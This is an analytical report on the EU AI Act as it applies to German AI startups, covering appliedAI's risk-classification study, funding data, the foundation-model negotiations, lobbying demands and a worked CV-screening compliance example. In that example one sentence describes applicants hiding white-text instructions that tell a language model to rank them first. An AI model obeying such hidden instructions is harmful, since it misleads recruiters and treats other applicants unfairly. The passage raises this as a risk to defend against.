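The appliedAI Institute for Europe reports that its tool was 89.6% accurate, based on 501 of 559 startups whose final class matched the one the models suggested. But the reviewers saw the suggestion before deciding, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions, so the figure measures how often they left it unchanged. A fair test of accuracy would have lawyers classify a sample without seeing the models' suggestions, ideally with more information than a website provides.

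The reviewers also never moved a startup into the high-risk class. The models may have caught every high-risk product, since they clearly erred on the side of caution. But reviewers who mainly check whether high-risk labels are justified can easily overlook a product that should have had one. It is also unclear how much they checked. According to one passage, people reviewed every classification; according to another, two reviewers checked "600-plus use cases", about one per startup.

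The high-risk share among all 628 startups is 23% if none of the 69 unclassified startups is high-risk, and 34% if all of them are. The classification also doesn't account for the exemption in Article 6(3), so some startups counted as high-risk may be exempt from the strict rules.

A quarter is probably a better estimate for German startups than the 33 to 50% in the 2022 survey. The two studies used different versions of the law and different groups of startups. But the survey covered only each startup's flagship product, while the Institute counted its riskiest one, so one would expect the Institute's share to be higher. It was lower, which suggests that the startups in the survey were more worried than they needed to be, or that worried startups were more likely to answer.

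### A quarter of startups is not a quarter of use cases

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's result does not refute the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15%, because the Institute counted startups, not applications.

A rough calculation, which the Institute did not make, shows how much this matters. The 559 classified startups have about 2,180 use cases if they average as many as the full group. If each of the 142 high-risk startups has only one high-risk use case, 6.5% of all use cases are high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their use cases are high-risk, the share is about 25%. The true figure is probably in between and could well be below 15%.

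The Institute could narrow this range, because its models classified all 2,451 use cases, but it has published only the results per startup. If reviewers did check only one use case per startup, the Institute would first need to check the remaining labels, because the models often raised false alarms.

The Institute's way of counting makes sense for the startups themselves, because a company with one high-risk product and three harmless ones still needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment. The 25% is therefore a reasonable guide to how many startups may need help with the strict rules, but it doesn't reliably show how much of their AI those rules cover.

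### Generative AI and the transparency obligations

Among the 111 generative AI startups in the study, 59% had transparency obligations and 13% were high-risk. Many offer chatbots or tools that create text and images, which are subject to these obligations but rarely high-risk.

As generative AI spreads, the share of high-risk startups should fall slightly and the share with transparency obligations should rise. A third of the companies on the 2025 list work on generative AI. Applying the Institute's results for generative and other startups to that list gives a high-risk share of about 23% and a share with transparency obligations of about 32%, assuming that newer startups resemble the older ones in each group.

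For many startups, the transparency obligations are also the more urgent concern, since most of them already apply and the high-risk duties do not.

### Funding

The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no clear sign in funding data that investors were avoiding high-risk startups, even though investors had predicted in 2022 that they would. High-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €8.7 million for those with transparency obligations and €5.7 million for low-risk ones. A few very large investments distort these averages. The median in each class was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million.

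The comparison could hardly have shown an effect of the Act. The Institute collected the funding data in July 2024, a month before the Act entered into force, and counted all the money the startups had raised by then. Much of it was invested before the law was final. Testing the predictions would require data on later investments, ideally in similar startups in different risk classes.

If the EU is right that the first year of compliance for one high-risk product costs €216,000 to €319,000, a startup that has raised €2 million would spend 11 to 16% of its funding on it. A startup that has raised €20 million would spend less than 2%.

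## What Liebl asks of lawmakers and what appliedAI offers companies

Liebl supports the aims of the AI Act but fears that it will hold European companies back. He made this case most fully in his signed foreword to Liebl and Klein's classification study in March 2023. He wrote that appliedAI wants AI to reflect European values and that the Act is the most important law for achieving this. But he added that it also means extra work and complexity for European industry, and therefore "a systemic disadvantage in the global race for AI leadership". He argued that Europe can shape AI only if it remains technologically and economically able to act. He still believed that the Act could succeed, and he promised that appliedAI would report practical problems to lawmakers and give companies tools and advice.

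Liebl had been blunter in appliedAI's December 2022 startup survey, where he called for less uncertainty and fewer high-risk cases overall. He also complained that startups already had to design their products for the Act without standards or tools to help them. In a joint foreword, he and the heads of several AI associations and startup centres warned that a one-sided debate about risks would leave Europe "shaped by others".

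### Do foreign rivals escape the Act?

Liebl's argument is weaker for sales within Europe than for sales elsewhere, because the Act covers every provider that sells in the EU. An American company offering recruitment software in Germany has the same duties as a startup from Munich. But the American company can grow at home first and spread the cost of compliance over more customers, while a European startup usually begins in the market where the duties apply.

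At a Science Media Center briefing in December 2023, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, compared the complaint to a carmaker's request to sell cars in Europe without seat belts or airbags.

The European Commission defends the Act on similar grounds. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may struggle to tell whether the rejection was unfair. The Commission considers the protection in older laws insufficient. Liebl does not dispute the aim, but he wants lawmakers to give opportunities as much weight as risks. He does not say in his foreword which protections he would give up.

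### Liebl's emphasis in 2026

By 2026 Liebl was mostly talking about other obstacles. In an interview with The Recursive (2026), a technology magazine, he said that Europe would lack the computing power, electricity and model developers to compete with the United States and China for the next three years. He estimated Europe's efforts at a hundredth to a thousandth of theirs. He therefore wants Europe to secure access to foreign models and compete in applying them, for example by building systems in which many AI agents share complex work. He also wants governments to back the companies with the most potential and not wait for the slowest.

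This is a more modest goal than the "global leadership in AI" in the joint foreword of 2022. His explanation for Europe's weakness has also changed. He now calls the shortage of growth capital Europe's major disadvantage compared with the United States, and he blames slow adoption on defensive established companies and sceptical German trade unions. He does not mention the AI Act, even in his last word on European AI strategy, where he talks about speed instead. But the interviewer did not ask about the Act, so he may well stand by his earlier criticism.

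The Act still matters for his new strategy, although he does not make the connection himself. If companies avoid any system that might be high-risk, unclear rules slow the adoption he is counting on.

### The dispute over foundation models

In late 2023, negotiations on the Act stalled over foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for all developers of these models (German AI Association, 2023), but three governments objected.

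Italy, France and Germany argued in their joint paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (November 2023) that the risks lie in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing a model's capabilities, limits and testing. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct this. They also rejected a two-tier system with stricter rules for some models.

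Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, argued against self-regulation at the Science Media Center briefing. He said companies can leave a voluntary code whenever they want, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk. He also thought binding rules would cost little. He cited a study by the think tank The Future Society, which estimated that complying with the Parliament's proposal would add about 1% to the cost of developing a top model. That is €600,000 for a model that costs €60 million. Few startups could afford either the compliance or the training.

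Wachter added that faults in a foundation model spread to every product built on it. She compared the model to a contaminated spring, saying it makes more sense to clean the spring than to fit every household with a filter. Daniel Privitera, who heads the research centre KIRA, took a middle position in an interview with Table.Media that November, arguing for strict rules only for the strongest models.

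The agreement that negotiators reached in December 2023 came closest to Privitera's position. It has two tiers:

- **All general-purpose models.** Providers must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.
- **Models with systemic risk.** Providers must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model belongs here if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Hacker had wanted a threshold of 10^24, while an earlier compromise proposal had suggested 10^26.

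Germany, France and Italy thus lost on both main points. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Part of the governments' idea remains in a code of practice, which the Commission recommends as a way to comply but which does not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models by October 2026.

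Liebl's own position on binding rules for the largest models is unknown. He and Klein discussed regulation and language models on the podcast episode *The legeslative lasagne* in 2023, months before the three governments published their paper. In the 2022 survey, Klein called it reasonable to regulate general-purpose AI, since most large models come from outside the EU, but warned that nobody had assessed the consequences. In the survey's recommendations, Liebl and his co-writers only asked lawmakers to consider startups that might count as providers of such AI.

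### appliedAI's demands and what became of them

The table compares the most important demands from both of Liebl and Klein's studies with the situation in late 2026. Many other organisations made similar demands, so it is impossible to say how much appliedAI contributed to the results.

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Narrower high-risk criteria, so that 5 to 15% of systems are affected | Partly met: Article 6(3) exempts some systems, but the effect on the total is unknown |
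| Clear definitions and worked examples | Largely met in the Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding |
| Fast, binding answers from a central European portal | Partly met: the Commission's AI Act Service Desk answers questions, but its answers do not bind authorities |
| Faster technical standards | Not met: one standard published by October 2026 |
| Attractive regulatory sandboxes | Delayed: the deadline moved from August 2026 to August 2027 |
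| Consideration for startups under the general-purpose AI rules | Largely met: the rules cover models, not the products that startups build on them |
| Lower compliance costs | Partly met: small companies may use simplified technical documentation |

The first demand is the hardest to defend because Liebl and Klein treat the Commission's forecast as a target. If more systems than expected can seriously harm people, the forecast was wrong, but that is no reason to regulate fewer of them. A better argument for narrower criteria would identify systems that the Act covers even though they do little harm.

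Narrower criteria can also make the law less clear. At the Science Media Center briefing, Wachter criticised the planned exemption, arguing that it would create considerable legal uncertainty and let companies argue their way out of the high-risk class. She would have preferred every system in a listed area to be high-risk automatically. That rule would be simpler to apply, but it would also include software that only sorts applications by date. Liebl's two wishes from 2022, less uncertainty and fewer high-risk cases, conflict here.

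The Digital Omnibus postponed the first high-risk duties because the standards were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have applied. By then, companies had spent months preparing for a deadline that might change. Another concern, raised by Wachter, is that industry writes most of the standards, while the two civil society organisations involved could observe but not vote.

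Startups in appliedAI's survey had varied views on sandboxes. Some wanted shared test data and advice on how to fix problems without being fined. One feared having to reveal how it had solved technical problems. Another doubted the idea because its product needed paying customers, whom it could find only in the real world. Funding might help more startups than sandboxes would, since 76 wanted additional money to cover compliance costs.

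The Institute has since turned to enforcement in Germany. Lajla Fetic, one of its experts, commented on the German bill for a Bundestag hearing in March 2026. Fetic (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, expected more than a hundred German authorities to share the supervision of AI, whereas Spain and Poland had each named one. She asked for:

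- a stronger coordinating role for the Bundesnetzagentur, so that authorities interpret the Act in the same way;
- a simpler route for small and medium-sized companies, with templates, checklists and standardised evidence;
- sandboxes with one lead authority and enough money for realistic tests as well as legal advice.

If Fetic is right about the number of authorities, the demand for quick and uniform answers will be difficult to meet in Germany, whatever the Commission's Service Desk offers.

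### Simplifying the Act without weakening it

Lawmakers could meet many of these demands without weakening protections for people. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society organisations and held a workshop with 15 participants. Both groups broadly supported the Act's aims and wanted earlier guidance, common standards and practical help. Companies complained about vague definitions, duplicate paperwork and unclear responsibility when several firms contribute to one system. Hacker and his colleagues concluded that lawmakers could solve many of these problems by clarifying the Act instead of deregulating.

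The 15 interviews show where companies and their critics agree, but they cannot show that a simplified Act would protect people equally well. Templates and clearer definitions pose little danger. The study also suggests leaving more of the oversight of AI in regulated products to the laws for each sector, and there the level of protection would depend on how well lawmakers adapt those laws. The civil society organisations were wary of reopening the Act at all. The German AI Association, whose members have to comply with the Act, supported the study.

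### Where appliedAI tells companies to start

While lawmakers argue about the rules, companies have to prepare for them. appliedAI's *Trustworthy AI* web page gives them a checklist of six steps:

1. Learn the basics of the Act.
2. Sort all AI use cases by risk class and make a plan for those that are high-risk or prohibited.
3. Assess whether the organisation and its technical processes are ready.
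4. Decide how much risk to allow in each group of use cases.
5. Set up a basic governance programme.
6. Introduce technical processes that meet the most basic requirements.

The technical processes, known as MLOps, are the routines a company uses to develop, deploy and monitor machine learning systems. They matter because much of the evidence the Act requires is easiest to collect automatically during development.

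Liebl and Klein gave more detailed advice in 2023. They recommended that companies classify a system early, involve technical, legal and commercial staff as well as users, and have a lawyer confirm the classification before a large investment. They advised buyers to ask the vendor for the risk class and check whether it still holds for their own use.

They also suggested concentrating on valuable systems in a low risk class. This is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, Europe gets less of the high-risk AI that could be most useful, such as medical AI. appliedAI warns lawmakers about this same outcome.

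### Following a CV-screening tool through the Act

Suppose a startup sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a manufacturer uses it to hire engineers. The startup is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. Their duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027.

**Inventory and risk class.** Both companies first record what the tool is for, who uses it and what data it processes. The tool is high-risk because it is used for recruitment. The exemption in Article 6(3) almost certainly does not apply, since ranking people by their qualifications and experience would count as profiling. The companies need to check the risk class again when they add features. For example, software that reads applicants' emotions from interview videos could be prohibited.

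**Risk management and data governance.** The startup has to identify how the tool could harm applicants and reduce those risks. The biggest risk probably comes from the training data. If the manufacturer mostly hired men in the past, a model trained on those decisions may learn to rank men higher. The startup must examine where its data came from, whom the data leaves out and whether it could lead to discrimination. It would then compare how the model ranks similarly qualified men and women, and correct the model if the rankings differ.

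**Documentation.** Before selling the tool, the startup describes its purpose, design, data, test results and known weaknesses in technical documentation for the authorities. The startup also gives the manufacturer instructions for use, which should say, for instance, that it has tested the tool only on German CVs.

The tool must automatically log events that help to trace problems, such as which version of the model ranked an applicant and when. These logs make it easier for both companies to investigate complaints, and each company generally has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

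Human oversight means that recruiters must be able to understand the ranking, ignore it and stop the system. An override button is not enough if recruiters have ten seconds per applicant and always accept the top five. The startup has to design the tool so that users remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and the manufacturer has to assign competent people with the authority to disagree with the ranking.

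The startup must state how accurate the tool is and protect it against manipulation. For example, applicants might use white text to hide instructions for a language model to rank them first.

In the conformity assessment, the startup checks its own compliance without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It also needs a quality management system and must keep monitoring the tool after the sale. Under Annex III, only biometric systems need outside certification when harmonised standards are missing, although Liebl and Klein warned in 2023 that every high-risk system would. The startup's main difficulty is justifying its own methods where a standard is missing.

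The manufacturer has to tell applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant can then ask it to explain what role the tool played in the decision. These duties are a burden for companies, but they address the problem the Commission cites to justify the Act.

### Guides, training and the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator

The Institute publishes *practical-ai-act*, a free online guide that helps engineers put such requirements into practice. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Legal notice* lists Liebl as legally responsible for the site's content, though he did not necessarily write it. The Institute also offers training, such as the introductory course on the Act that Klein (2025) taught at the Munich chamber of commerce in July 2025.

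In her Bundestag statement, Fetic recommended that Germany build on and expand the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, the Institute's largely local support programme. This would also benefit the Institute.

Researchers at three Bavarian universities are working on a more ambitious approach. In MCML's *Gitta Kutyniok on Supporting Companies With the EU’s AI Act* (2025), the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok said they want to translate the Act's legal requirements into a formal structure, so that there are very clear guidelines for explaining and assessing AI systems. This may work for logging or documentation, but it is harder to see how a formula could decide whether a recruiter's oversight is meaningful.

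It is unclear how many companies use appliedAI's checklist, guide or courses, or whether those that do comply faster or more cheaply. Schnitzer and colleagues tested a self-service questionnaire with mixed results, which suggests some caution about such tools. Fetic wants the Bundesnetzagentur to count the users of its advice service, measure how long they wait and have them rate the help they receive, with a first review after 12 months. appliedAI could evaluate its own services in the same way.
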